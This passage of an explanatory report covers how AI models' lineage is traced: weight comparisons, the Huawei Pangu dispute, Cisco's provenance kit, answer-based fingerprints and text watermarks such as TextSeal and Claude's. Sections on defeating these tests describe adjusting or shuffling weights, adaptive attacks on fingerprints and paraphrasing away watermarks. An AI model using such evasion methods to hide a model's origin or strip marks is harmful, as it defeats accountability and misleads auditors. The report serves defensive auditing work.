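| Thakur and Khoury | Both sets of weights, and unrelated models of the same shape | No | No |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | A sample of the weights | Not if the number of layers differs | No |
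| Ogawa and colleagues | Probabilities for chosen texts, and a list of tasks | Not tested | Yes |

Dates may show which model descends from the other. A signed log entry showing that A existed before the suspect would rule out the suspect as A's parent, though both could still descend from a third model.

### Reflection-70B and Pangu

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection-70B as a breakthrough model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1. Users who compared the published weights with Meta's concluded that the model was derived from the older Llama 3. Shumer replied that a faulty upload had mixed up several models, and later apologised for announcing the model too early. Bin Adil and Aamir count this as a case where comparing weights showed that a developer's claims did not hold up.

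The comparison was good evidence about the uploaded files, but it couldn't show whether Shumer had a different, better model on his own computers. If he had published a hash of the model he tested when he announced it, anyone could have checked whether the upload matched.

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was more directly about a model's origin. On 4 July 2025 an entity called HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) on GitHub. The paper argued that Huawei had built Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by "upcycling", which means enlarging an existing model and training it further. It measured how widely the attention weights were spread in each layer, and the resulting curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927. The Chinese technology site TMTPost reported that HonestAGI also pointed to a copyright notice from the Qwen team in Huawei's published code.

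Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the lab said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". It also said it had made key innovations in the architecture. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab acknowledged drawing on other open-source code. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy.

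The copyright notice is weak evidence, because reusing Qwen's code doesn't require using its weights. The correlation of 0.927 deserves more attention, because it is well above the range of about 0.3 to 0.7 that Bin Adil and Aamir give as usual for unrelated models. But HonestAGI's measure reduces each layer's millions of attention weights to a few numbers, and similar designs or training methods could produce similar curves. Nobody has shown how often unrelated models in a large and varied collection score above 0.9.

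The public evidence therefore justifies suspicion but doesn't establish copying. Huawei released the model on 30 June, so a neutral expert could try to match individual hidden units, as in Zhu and colleagues' robust test. A strong match would be much harder to explain without copying than a correlation between two curves. Failing to find one would do less to clear Huawei, because upcycling followed by long training could have weakened any traces of copying.

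### Cisco's toolkit and its standard of evidence

Companies that download models have the same problem on a smaller scale, since they may not know what they are running. Cisco released a free tool for them, the Model Provenance Kit, in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). The kit can compare two models or search for a model's relatives in a database of about 150 base models.

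The kit starts with the models' configuration files and turns to the weights if those files are inconclusive. It then combines five measurements into a score from 0 to 1. Some of the measurements resemble modelDNA's, and others use the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. Cisco also calculates how similar the models' tokenizers are but leaves this out of the score because unrelated developers often use the same tokenizer.

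With a cut-off of 0.70, the kit misclassified 4 of 111 test pairs. Cisco attributes these errors to extreme changes, such as cutting a 12-layer model to 4 layers and halving its width, or completely rebuilding its vocabulary. This suggests the kit missed 4 of the 55 related pairs and wrongly linked none of the 56 unrelated ones. As with modelDNA, there are too few unrelated pairs to establish a very low false-positive rate.

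Cisco also published rules for deciding when two models are related, which it calls a constitution. Two models are related if one model's training started from the other's weights, if someone converted or merged one into the other, or if one was distilled from the other. Sharing an architecture, a tokenizer or training data doesn't count. This seems to conflict with the first stage of the kit, where Cisco says identical architecture specifications can be enough to classify two models as related.

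Cisco's definition includes distillation, so Cisco would call A and its student related, while Thakur and Khoury would call them unrelated. Neither definition is wrong, but a report that says "related" without defining it could start a needless dispute. Cisco's kit compares weights, so it can't be relied on to find links made by distillation.

To establish a link, Cisco accepts three kinds of evidence:

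- official documentation that names the parent and the method;
- a direct check of the checkpoints, by matching hashes, comparing layers or repeating the conversion;
- outside analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited.

Cisco's rule is to call models independent if the evidence is ambiguous. Like Bin Adil and Aamir, Cisco would rather miss a link than make a false accusation. But "widely cited" is a poor test, since an accusation like HonestAGI's can spread widely before anyone checks it.

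Cisco later used the kit to study models with mixed origins, together with VAIL, a company that fingerprints models by their behaviour. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, examined NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA built some of these from Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama, and others from its own weights. For each one, the study found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models:

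| Nemotron models built from | Qwen share by weights | Qwen share by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the groups in the order expected from NVIDIA's documentation. Sorting the models by their publisher's country would label them all American, even though some began as Chinese models. But these results are averages over groups, so they can't establish the parent of any one model. Chang and colleagues add that similarity doesn't show whether the original developer still has any access to the model.

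NVIDIA's own models resembled Qwen in behaviour more than in weights. One possible reason is that NVIDIA trained on text generated by Qwen models, which would affect behaviour without passing on weights. The two catalogues also contained different models, so the study can't show whether the training text was the cause.

### What can defeat these tests

Long retraining weakens the evidence gradually. CodeLlama's score of 0.336 was still far above those of the unrelated models, and Zhu and colleagues' test still clearly detected Llemma's lineage. But both developers were trying to improve a model and had no reason to hide its origin. Someone with the money to retrain a stolen model for much longer, while deliberately moving its weights away from the original, might manage to hide its origin. Bin Adil and Aamir explicitly say that their tool does not cover such an opponent.

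Less damaging disguises may also work. Thakur and Khoury simulated an attacker who adjusts the weights to lower the lineage score while keeping the outputs similar. The score fell to the level of an unrelated model, and the network's loss rose by only 1.5%, which a thief would readily accept. Pushing the score reliably below that level raised the loss by 12%. The experiment used a small network, so the increases for a language model could be quite different.

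Shuffling the hidden units defeats three of modelDNA's four features wherever they compare weights position by position, but it doesn't change the singular values. The tool reports this combination as an anomaly. It deserves an auditor's serious attention because ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to reorder units.

Most of the tests in this section don't work if the architecture has changed. The robust matching test still does, but it needs much more computation than comparing a few samples. Other researchers compare the models' internal activity, but CKA, a popular measure of this, often gives high similarity scores to models with no common ancestry. *FNF* reports consistently high CKA scores for clearly unrelated models.

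Searching a whole hub would also require far more comparisons than anyone has tested. At two minutes each, fingerprinting the 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face would take one computer 11 years, or a thousand computers about four days. Comparing every model with every other would mean checking 4.2 trillion pairs. Even if one unrelated pair in a billion matched by mistake, the search would produce about 4,200 false links.

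The exact test's p-values are small enough to remain significant after correcting for a search of this size, as long as the test's assumptions hold. A training method that treats hidden units differently according to their position would violate those assumptions, and a mislabelled file could too. The other tests have no comparable guarantee.

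## Recognising a model from its answers

If the law firm sells its contract model only as an online service, an auditor who suspects that the model descends from A has only black-box access to it. Checking whether a service runs its declared model doesn't help, because the firm never claimed to be running A, and fine-tuning should have changed A's answers anyway. The auditor needs a fingerprint, which is a trait of A that survives fine-tuning and that unrelated models lack. Some fingerprints arise naturally in training, and developers plant others before release.

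### Comparing the suspect with unrelated models

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare the suspect's agreement with A to its agreement with control models, which are known not to be its ancestors:

1. Collect short, unfinished texts at random, leaving out those with an obvious next word, such as "To be or not to".
2. Ask the suspect, A and the controls for the next token of each text.
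3. Calculate how often the suspect agrees with A, and how often it agrees with each control.
4. Report a match only if the agreement with A is significantly higher than the agreement with every control, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Suppose the firm's model agrees with A on 520 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 430. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100,000. With the same percentages but only 100 prompts, it would arise about 1 time in 10.

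Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face in two groups, one with 1 to 4 billion parameters and the other with under 1 billion:

| Prompts | Matches that were correct (larger / smaller models) | Descendants found (larger / smaller models) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% / 95% | 81% / 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% / 94% | 86% / 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% / 92% | 89% / 77% |

More prompts found more descendants but also produced more false matches, which is unusual for a statistical test. This happened because the test measures resemblance. With enough prompts, it can detect even slight resemblances, some of which have causes other than descent, such as similar training data. A tiny p-value therefore shows that the suspect is more like A than like the controls, but the auditor still has to determine the cause.

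The choice of controls matters a great deal, since two medical models from different developers may give similar answers because both specialise in medicine. When Nikolić and colleagues picked only four controls at random, 55% of matches were correct among the larger models and under 10% among the smaller ones, which included more specialised models. An auditor testing the law firm's model should include other legal models among the controls.

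Choosing better prompts reduces the number of queries needed. Nikolić and colleagues selected prompts on which the known models disagreed, and got about the same accuracy from 500 of these as from 3,000 random ones.

### Looking for shared mistakes

Comparing exact tokens can also fail because a hidden instruction or a different chat format can change an answer's wording without changing its meaning. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) avoid this in *Stemma* by asking multiple-choice questions. A model's choices divide the possible questions into "decision regions", one for each option, and a descendant should inherit much of that division from its parent.

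Questions that A answers correctly do little to identify it, because other good models answer them correctly too. Stemma therefore searches 3,000 public exam questions for ones where A chooses the same wrong option in at least three of four orderings of the options, and an unrelated model seldom chooses it. The auditor gives the suspect model the best 40 questions in all four orderings, for a total of 160 queries, and counts how often it chooses A's wrong option. The method's name comes from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars use shared variants to work out which copy came from which.

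In one example, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the original on 39 of 40 selected questions. The unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched the original on 10, the number expected from random guessing. On 40 random questions, the chat version matched on 32 and Qwen3-1.7B on 21.

The main test used 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, including fine-tuned, merged and quantized versions. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma found 87.8% of related pairs, while Nikolić and colleagues' test found 19.4%. Much of that gap came from differences in prompt format. When Zhang, Safronov and Martin gave every model plain text, Stemma found 89.8% and the best of the older methods found 81.6%.

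A 1% false-positive rate is fine for a single suspect, but it would produce about 1,000 false flags in a screen of 100,000 models. "Related" also includes siblings, so a match doesn't show that A is the parent. The models labelled as distilled in the benchmark started from the source model's weights and then learned from another model's text. Finding them is evidence that Stemma detects descent, but it doesn't show whether Stemma can detect students that share no weights with their teacher.

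Models that reason at length before answering are harder to compare by their text, because one random choice early on can change everything that follows. In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how probable each token in the suspect's answers would have been under A and under three unrelated models. A small neural network, trained in advance, turns these probabilities into a score. At a 3% false-positive rate, the method found 89% to 93% of the variants of three reasoning models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. For ordinary models, the detection rate ranged from 100% for Qwen2.5-7B to 54% for Llama 3.1 8B, where an older method found 74%.

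### Returning a set of ancestors

If someone fine-tunes the law firm's model again on tax rulings, the result has two ancestors, and a test that names only the closest match will leave one out. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, build a set of likely ancestors from a list of candidates:

1. For each prompt, measure how far each candidate's answer is from the suspect's. Find the candidate with the lowest average distance.
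2. Shuffle the distances among the candidates, separately for each prompt, and see how close the closest one now appears. Do this 1,000 times.
3. If no more than 5% of the shuffles produce a candidate that stands out as much as the real one, move the real one into the set and start again with the rest. Otherwise stop.

Qiu and colleagues used 455 models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, and up to 100,000 prompts per model. When they placed two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set their method selected contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. The results levelled off somewhere between 15,000 and 70,000 prompts, which is at least 90 times as many queries as Stemma needs.

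The method's 95% confidence level means that, given enough prompts, the set will include every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. An unrelated model that happens to resemble the suspect can also get in, so 95% isn't the chance that each model in the set is an ancestor. The guarantee also doesn't cover an ancestor that now resembles the suspect no more than the unrelated candidates do. Qiu and colleagues suggest using the set to decide which models deserve a more demanding check, which seems the right use for it.

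### The order of the training data

None of these tests can rule out that two developers trained similar models on similar data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) that such models can behave more like each other than like their own descendants. Their solution is to use the random order in which A's developer fed the training text to A, which another developer is very unlikely to match by accident.

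The order of the training texts leaves a trace because memorisation fades during training, an effect that Choi and colleagues also use to check training records. On average, the finished model predicts texts from late in training slightly better because its memorisation of them has had less time to fade. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) compares this to a palimpsest, a reused parchment on which older writing remains faintly visible.

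The test takes a random sample of A's training texts and works as follows:

1. Get the log-probability that the suspect assigns to each text.
2. Subtract the log-probability from an unrelated model, because some texts are easier to predict than others.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the results and the texts' positions in A's training.

If the suspect has no connection to A's training run, every order of the texts was equally likely, so a standard formula gives an exact p-value. This holds even if the suspect's developer used the same texts. Ordinary tests of whether a model trained on a particular text have no such guarantee. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that nobody can bound their false-positive rate, because nobody knows how the model would have behaved without that text.

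The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 texts could easily be due to chance, with a p-value of about 0.16, but over a million texts the p-value would be about 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They used 100,000 tokens for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged, so evading the test this way would leave a thief with a much worse model. The test also exposed a mislabelled Pythia model, probably the one that *Lagged Coupling* later found by hashing the files.

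To use the test, A's developer must have shuffled the training data and kept:

- the training texts, or at least a random sample of them;
- each text's position in the training, or the random seed and code needed to work it out again.

If training had several phases, shuffling the data within one phase is enough, and the test uses the order from that phase. The developer doesn't have to alter the model or keep the order secret. A developer that won't disclose all of its data could give an outside auditor part of the record, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

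The auditor should also ask for proof that the order is genuine. A dishonest developer could sort some texts by the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to them and present the result as A's training order. Publishing a hash of the real order before that model existed would prevent this.

A match shows that the suspect is connected to A's training run, but not necessarily that it started from A's weights. Another model trained on the same texts in the same order could also match, and in principle so could a student model trained on A's answers.

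Many services return only text, without probabilities. Kuditipudi and colleagues still got low p-values by estimating each probability roughly from a single answer. They also tried to identify A from a document, without access to the suspect. They first counted phrases that the document shares with different parts of the training data, but this needed at least several hundred thousand tokens, far more than a typical document contains. Another method needed far fewer tokens. They repeated the last part of A's training on reshuffled data and checked whether the original A predicted the document unusually well. With two OLMo 2 7B checkpoints for comparison, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of about 0.001. These p-values are approximate, and the results varied widely.

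### Planting secret answers

A developer who plans ahead can train A to give specific answers to secret prompts. If a suspect service gives the same answers, it is probably running A or a descendant. The model behaves normally until somebody sends one of these prompts, unlike a model that marks all the text it generates.

The prompts should look like ordinary queries, or a service could recognise and refuse them. The answers have to be unusual enough that other models seldom give them. But training a model to give absurd answers to sensible questions makes it worse at other tasks, which limited earlier schemes to a few hundred prompt-answer pairs.

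In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) choose answers that are sensible but uncommon. The developer has A rank the next tokens by probability, skips the most likely ones that together account for 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. While training A on the pairs, the developer also mixes in ordinary text and keeps pulling the weights back towards their original values. Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 pairs in Llama 3.1 8B with little loss of performance.

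Having so many pairs helps because testing a service may reveal the prompts to its operator, who can then block them. The developer can also plant a different set in each customer's copy, then use a leaked copy's answers to identify which customer had it. Customers might compare their copies to find the differences, so Nasery and colleagues give each pair to a random selection of copies. In experiments with 2,048 copies and three customers working together, about 500 pairs per copy were enough to identify at least one of the three almost every time.

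### How many matches are enough

Suppose an unrelated model gives any one planted answer with probability 1 in 1,000, and the auditor tries 10 prompts. If the matches are independent, the chance of at least m matches is the sum, for j from m to 10, of:

(number of ways to choose j prompts from 10) × 0.001^j × 0.999^(10 − j)

The last column applies this to the 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face, as if each one held an unrelated model:

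| Matches out of 10 | Chance for an unrelated model | Expected false flags |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1 in 100 | 29,000 |
| At least 2 | 1 in 22,000 | 130 |
| At least 3 | 1 in 8.4 million | 0.3 |

Three matches would therefore be very strong evidence, even in a search of the whole site, but this depends heavily on matches on different prompts being independent. Suppose 1 in every 10,000 unrelated models has some trait, perhaps from unusual training data, that makes it give each planted answer half the time. The average chance of a match on any one prompt rises only from 0.001 to about 0.00105, so an auditor who checked the prompts one at a time would notice nothing. But the chance of three or more matches rises nearly 800-fold, to about 1 in 10,600, and the search would produce about 270 false flags.

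The developer can avoid relying on how unrelated models behave by choosing each answer in a separate secret draw. In Nasery and colleagues' scheme, each answer is one of three equally likely tokens. A model that has never encountered the list can't do better than a 1 in 3 chance on each prompt, whatever its habits, and its successes are independent because the draws were. For M prompts and k possible answers, the chance of more than m matches is at most:

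exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

With k = 3, more than 60 matches out of 100 would happen less than once in a million times. This calculation is much more cautious than the one in the table, so it needs more prompts, but the auditor doesn't have to guess how often unrelated models give the answers. The test fails if the list leaks, because somebody could then train an innocent model on it. The developer should publish a hash of the list in advance to prove that it didn't write the list after seeing the suspect's answers.

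### What planted answers survive

Fine-tuning erases some planted answers. When Nasery and colleagues planted 8,192 pairs, then fine-tuned the model on a common set of instructions, more than 60% survived. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) tested the same scheme on three models fine-tuned on French conversations, and the success rate fell to zero on all three. It also fell to zero on two of them when the service merely added hidden instructions in English, which many services do routinely.

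Other studies disagree about an older scheme whose prompts contain rare tokens. *DNF* (2026) found that all of the scheme's answers survived two further rounds of fine-tuning, while *KinGuard* (2026) found the scheme unreliable after fine-tuning on other data. Both found that a scheme using natural-language questions lost every answer. Answers to prompts unlike ordinary text may last longer because later training seldom includes similar text, but an operator can also spot such prompts more easily.

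Merging has similar effects. In *DNF*, the natural-language scheme had largely disappeared once the two models had roughly equal shares, and the rare-token scheme lasted longer. *KinGuard* reports that merging quickly erased both, while its own scheme kept a success rate near 100%. *ForgetMark* (2026) also reports that its mark survived merging well, but the mark gradually faded with further fine-tuning. Quantization seems to be less of a problem, at least for *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), whose fingerprints survived it and, in most models, fine-tuning too. Each of these studies reports good results for its own scheme on self-selected data, so a developer should test a scheme on its own model before relying on it.

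These experiments all involve ordinary changes to a model. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested whether a service's operator could deliberately avoid recognition. Their attacks defeated all ten of the recent fingerprinting schemes they studied, and the models remained useful to customers. Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang, Safronov and Martin also say that their tests don't cover operators who adapt to them. If the law firm has simply ignored A's licence, a few hundred queries may well expose it, but a thief who expects the test could run A and still pass.

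## Watermarks added as text is generated

Most of the tests described so far require access to the suspect model, or at least to a service that runs it. An auditor who has only a document can check for an output watermark, which is a pattern in the text itself. To add one, the model's operator uses a secret key to determine the random choices the model makes as it writes. Anyone who has the key can later test a text for the pattern.

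### How a model picks its next token

At each step, the serving software turns the model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities.

Some of these draws are hardly random. Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* compares two cases. After "the capital of Germany is", a good model puts almost all the probability on "Berlin". When the model is describing cold weather, "grey" and "overcast" may be about equally likely, and most readers would accept either.

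Anyone who knows the random seed can repeat these draws, as in the Token-DiFR test of live services. A watermarking service calculates the seed from its secret key and the last few tokens of the text. The choices look just as random to a reader, but someone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the text follows it.

### The Gumbel-max scheme

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. His scheme is called Gumbel-max. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, a paper from Meta, set it out in full. For each new token, the software does the following:

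1. It takes the last few tokens of the text and the secret key.
2. For every candidate token v, it uses these to compute a pseudorandom number R_v between 0 and 1.
3. It raises each R_v to the power 1/p_v, where p_v is the model's probability for that token, and picks the token with the largest result.

Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 0.5, and their random numbers are 0.62 and 0.87. The exponent is 2 for both, which gives 0.38 and 0.76, so "grey" is chosen. If the probabilities were 0.9 for "overcast" and 0.1 for "grey", the same random numbers would give 0.59 and 0.25, and "overcast" would be chosen. The less likely a token is, the closer its random number must be to 1 for it to be chosen.

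Averaged over all possible keys, each token is chosen with exactly the probability that the model gave it, so researchers call such a scheme distortion-free. This works because −ln(R_v) / p_v behaves like a random waiting time with an average of 1/p_v, which means likely tokens tend to have shorter times. The token with the largest R_v^(1/p_v) has the shortest time, and for waiting times of this kind, each token's chance of having the shortest is proportional to its rate, p_v.

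The detector doesn't need the model. It splits the text into tokens, uses the key to recompute the random number R for each token that actually appears, and adds up:

score = sum of −ln(1 − R) over the text

In text not marked with this key, the values of R are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each term then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the score for a text of T tokens should average T, with a standard deviation of √T. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high values of R, which raise the score. The p-value is calculated from the gamma distribution. The detector should count a repeated phrase only once, because the same tokens always produce the same R.

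### How much text the detector needs

A 200-token text might have two equally likely words to choose from at half its positions and no choice at the other half. Where there is a choice, the watermark selects the word with the larger R, so −ln(1 − R) averages 1.5. Where there is none, R doesn't affect which token appears, and the average stays at 1. The expected score is therefore 100 × 1.5 + 100 × 1 = 250. Unmarked text of the same length has an expected score of 200, with a standard deviation of about 14.

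| Tokens | Expected score, unmarked | Expected score, marked | Standard deviation, unmarked | p-value of the expected marked score | Chance that one of 1,000 wrong keys does as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 62.5 | 7 | 0.05 | Almost certain |
| 200 | 200 | 250 | 14 | 0.0005 | About 40% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 32 | 10⁻¹³ | About 1 in 10 billion |

Longer texts give much better evidence because the gap between the two expected scores grows in proportion to length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of length. With a cut-off of 0.001, the detector would flag a little under 60% of marked texts like the 200-token one and almost all marked texts with 1,000 tokens.

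The last column matters if a developer uses many keys, perhaps one for each customer. An auditor who tries 1,000 keys on an innocent 200-token text has a roughly 40% chance of finding one that gives a score of 250 or more. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, the auditor would have to use a cut-off of 0.00001 for each key. A typical marked text of this kind needs about 340 tokens to meet that cut-off, compared with about 100 tokens for a single key at a 1% cut-off.

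Checking huge numbers of texts also produces more false alarms, just as screening huge numbers of models does. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that OpenAI built a text watermark but decided in 2024 not to release it, partly because of false alarms.

The amount of choice the model had matters as much as length. If only a tenth of the 200 positions had offered two words, the expected score would be 210, which unmarked text reaches about a quarter of the time. Sander and colleagues show that a marked text's expected score exceeds its length by at least 0.645 times its entropy, which measures the total amount of choice. Each choice between two equally likely words adds 0.69 to the entropy, so this lower bound is about 245 in the original example, slightly below the true expected score of 250.

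### Green lists and tournaments

Green-list marking changes the model's probabilities. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) describes the best-known version, in which a hash of the previous token splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token before it samples the next one. If the only candidates were one green token and one equally likely red token, a bonus of 2 would raise the green token's probability from 50% to 88%.

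The detector counts green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7. A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations higher. The bonus makes the model choose green tokens more often than it otherwise would, which Nemecek and colleagues say reduces quality modestly but measurably. They also mention a variant that uses the same green list throughout, which withstands editing better but is easier for an outsider to reverse-engineer.

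Google's SynthID-Text uses a tournament to choose each token. The software draws a set of candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, so likely tokens may appear more than once. It hashes each candidate with a key and the preceding tokens to give the candidate a value of 0 or 1. It then compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the one with the higher value and breaks ties at random. The winners are paired again in the next round, with new values computed from a different key.

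Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely to be drawn, and "overcast" has a value of 1 and "grey" a value of 0. In a one-round tournament between two draws, "grey" wins only if both draws are "grey", so "overcast" wins 75% of the time. The values may be reversed after other words, and over many keys each word wins half the time. More rounds make the preference stronger. The detector averages the values of the chosen tokens over the whole text, and this average should be about one half if the text is unmarked.

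Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024 and compared nearly 20 million live responses with and without it. *Watermarking* (2026) reports that users' feedback showed no statistically significant loss of quality, and that the mark usually depends on the previous four tokens. SynthID's detector can also return "uncertain", which seems wise because a short text provides little evidence.

### TextSeal

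With Gumbel-max, the same prompt and key always produce the same answer. A user who asks for another version gets the first one again, and a model that repeats a phrase can get stuck in a loop. TextSeal, Meta's watermark, solves this by using two keys and picking one at random at each step. By default, it picks the second key 10% of the time. The text doesn't reveal which key produced each token, so the detector computes both scores and weights them by how often each key is used.

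TextSeal's detector also gives more weight to tokens where several alternatives were plausible. It estimates which tokens these are by running the text through a second model, which can be much smaller than the one that generated it. With a compressed 0.8-billion-parameter model, this weighting lowered the median p-value from about 1 in 60,000 to about 1 in 1.6 million. Using the original 27-billion-parameter model lowered it to about 1 in 160 million, but needed 50 GB of GPU memory instead of 1.4 GB.

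The third addition searches a longer document for marked passages. A 12,000-token report contains roughly 960 overlapping windows of various lengths, and testing each of them creates the same problem as trying 960 keys. TextSeal's detector corrects for this. In a document of that length with one 400-token marked passage, it still gave a p-value below 0.0001, while a test of the whole document failed on documents longer than about 4,000 tokens. In an 8,000-token document, the detector found 400 marked tokens when Sander and colleagues split them into three pieces, but not when they split them into five.

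People could not see the mark. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, raters preferred the marked answer 643 times and the unmarked one 620 times, and the rest were ties. On a million Wikipedia passages, the false-positive rate never exceeded the rate the theory predicted. Marking added at most 0.3% to the time to generate each token.

Detection was weaker on short answers. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered questions in the same five languages, with about 150 tokens per answer, the detector found only 63% of the marked answers at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even though nobody had edited them.

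Coding performance also fell slightly. Sander and colleagues describe a drop of one or two points, but their scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell by 3.7 points. They attribute this to a missing line that imports a standard library, and found that changing the random seed also produces differences of this size. The comparison with SynthID deserves some caution because TextSeal's own developers ran it. They used SynthID's simpler detector and left out its trained one because, they say, it gives no guaranteed false-positive rate.

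### Claude's watermark

Anthropic explained its watermark on 14 August 2026. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, in which a key and a few preceding words determine choices that would otherwise depend on a random number. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark applies to all text from models launched on or after 2 August, in every product and worldwide. Anthropic introduced it to comply with EU law and was also adding it to older models.

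Anthropic acknowledges several limits. The mark is weak in short passages and in factual ones where only one word is right. Code usually contains less of it than prose, although comments in the code can carry it. If Claude only corrects the grammar of someone's essay, it may add too few words for the mark to be detected. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout, even though a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word. A detection therefore shows that Claude was probably involved, but doesn't show whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it.

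Anthropic also states that neither the mark nor its key contains anything about the user, their organisation or the conversation. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders can't check this. The published SynthID method stores no user information, but an operator that gave each customer a different key could trace a text to a customer by checking which key matched. The text would look the same to outsiders whether customers shared a key or had their own. Only an audit of Anthropic's keys could settle the question, and nobody has reported one.

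Stellman (2026) reports in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that Anthropic promised a public detection service but had not opened it to most people by 20 November. Publishing the key instead would let anyone make a text look like Claude's, because the key used to detect the mark can also produce it. A detection service avoids this, but its users have to trust the company that runs it.

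### Naming a provider and naming a checkpoint

Anthropic describes its watermark as identifying text written by Claude, but not which version of Claude wrote it. That is enough for a reader who wants to know whether AI was involved. An auditor can use a watermark to trace text to one withdrawn checkpoint only if the developer gave that checkpoint its own key.

Some evidence suggests that several Claude models share watermark keys. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, asked Claude models to write out a 40-digit number and then choose one of four fruits. The numbers differed only in their last digit. A watermark that depends on the preceding tokens should favour different fruits after different digits, and models with the same keys should favour the same fruit after the same digit.

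On Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic listed as marked, the share choosing the most popular fruit varied by 57 percentage points between digits. It varied by 12 points on Sonnet 5 and by 7 points on Haiku 4.5, both unmarked in September. By November, Anthropic had listed these two as marked. Sonnet 5's variation had risen to 47 points, and its pattern across the digits correlated with Fable's at 0.86. Two other marked models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, had similar patterns.

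The result is suggestive but not conclusive. An unmarked Qwen model showed a variation of 59 points in the same test, so the size of Fable's variation doesn't prove that Fable is marked. Fable also refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than others, which broke one of Desyatirikov's own conditions for declaring a detection. The change in Sonnet 5 is much better evidence because the model's name and the prompts stayed the same. But Haiku 4.5 hardly changed after Anthropic listed it as marked, and nobody has explained why.

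Giving each checkpoint a separate key would be technically easy. With 20 checkpoints, the auditor would try 20 keys and multiply the p-value by 20, so the p-value of 0.0005 in the 200-token example would become 0.01. A multi-bit watermark can also identify the checkpoint, by encoding a message in the text. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 checkpoints. In the simplest design, the software uses the message as an input when it calculates the random numbers, and the detector tries all 1,024 messages. The p-value must then be multiplied by 1,024, just as it would be with 1,024 keys.

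Even a separate key identifies a checkpoint only indirectly. The key belongs to the serving software, which would produce the same mark with different weights. If a developer updated model A without changing the key, the detector could not tell the old version's texts from the new version's. The auditor would therefore need a reliable record of which weights ran with which key and when. An attestation from protected hardware could provide this by listing a hash of the key beside the hash of the weights.

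### Short, factual and rewritten text

Nemecek and colleagues tested Google's published SynthID code on two open models. On prose, turning on the watermark changed quality no more than changing the random seed did. On code, it lowered correctness by three points for one model and had no measurable effect on the other. The detector did little better than chance on code, so an auditor can't expect to identify which model wrote a program from its watermark.

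Light editing usually leaves enough of the mark to detect. If the random numbers depend on the previous four tokens, replacing one token can break the match at that token and the next four, but the rest of the text still matches. Paraphrasing the whole text or translating it with an unmarked model does much more damage. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes Claude's mark.

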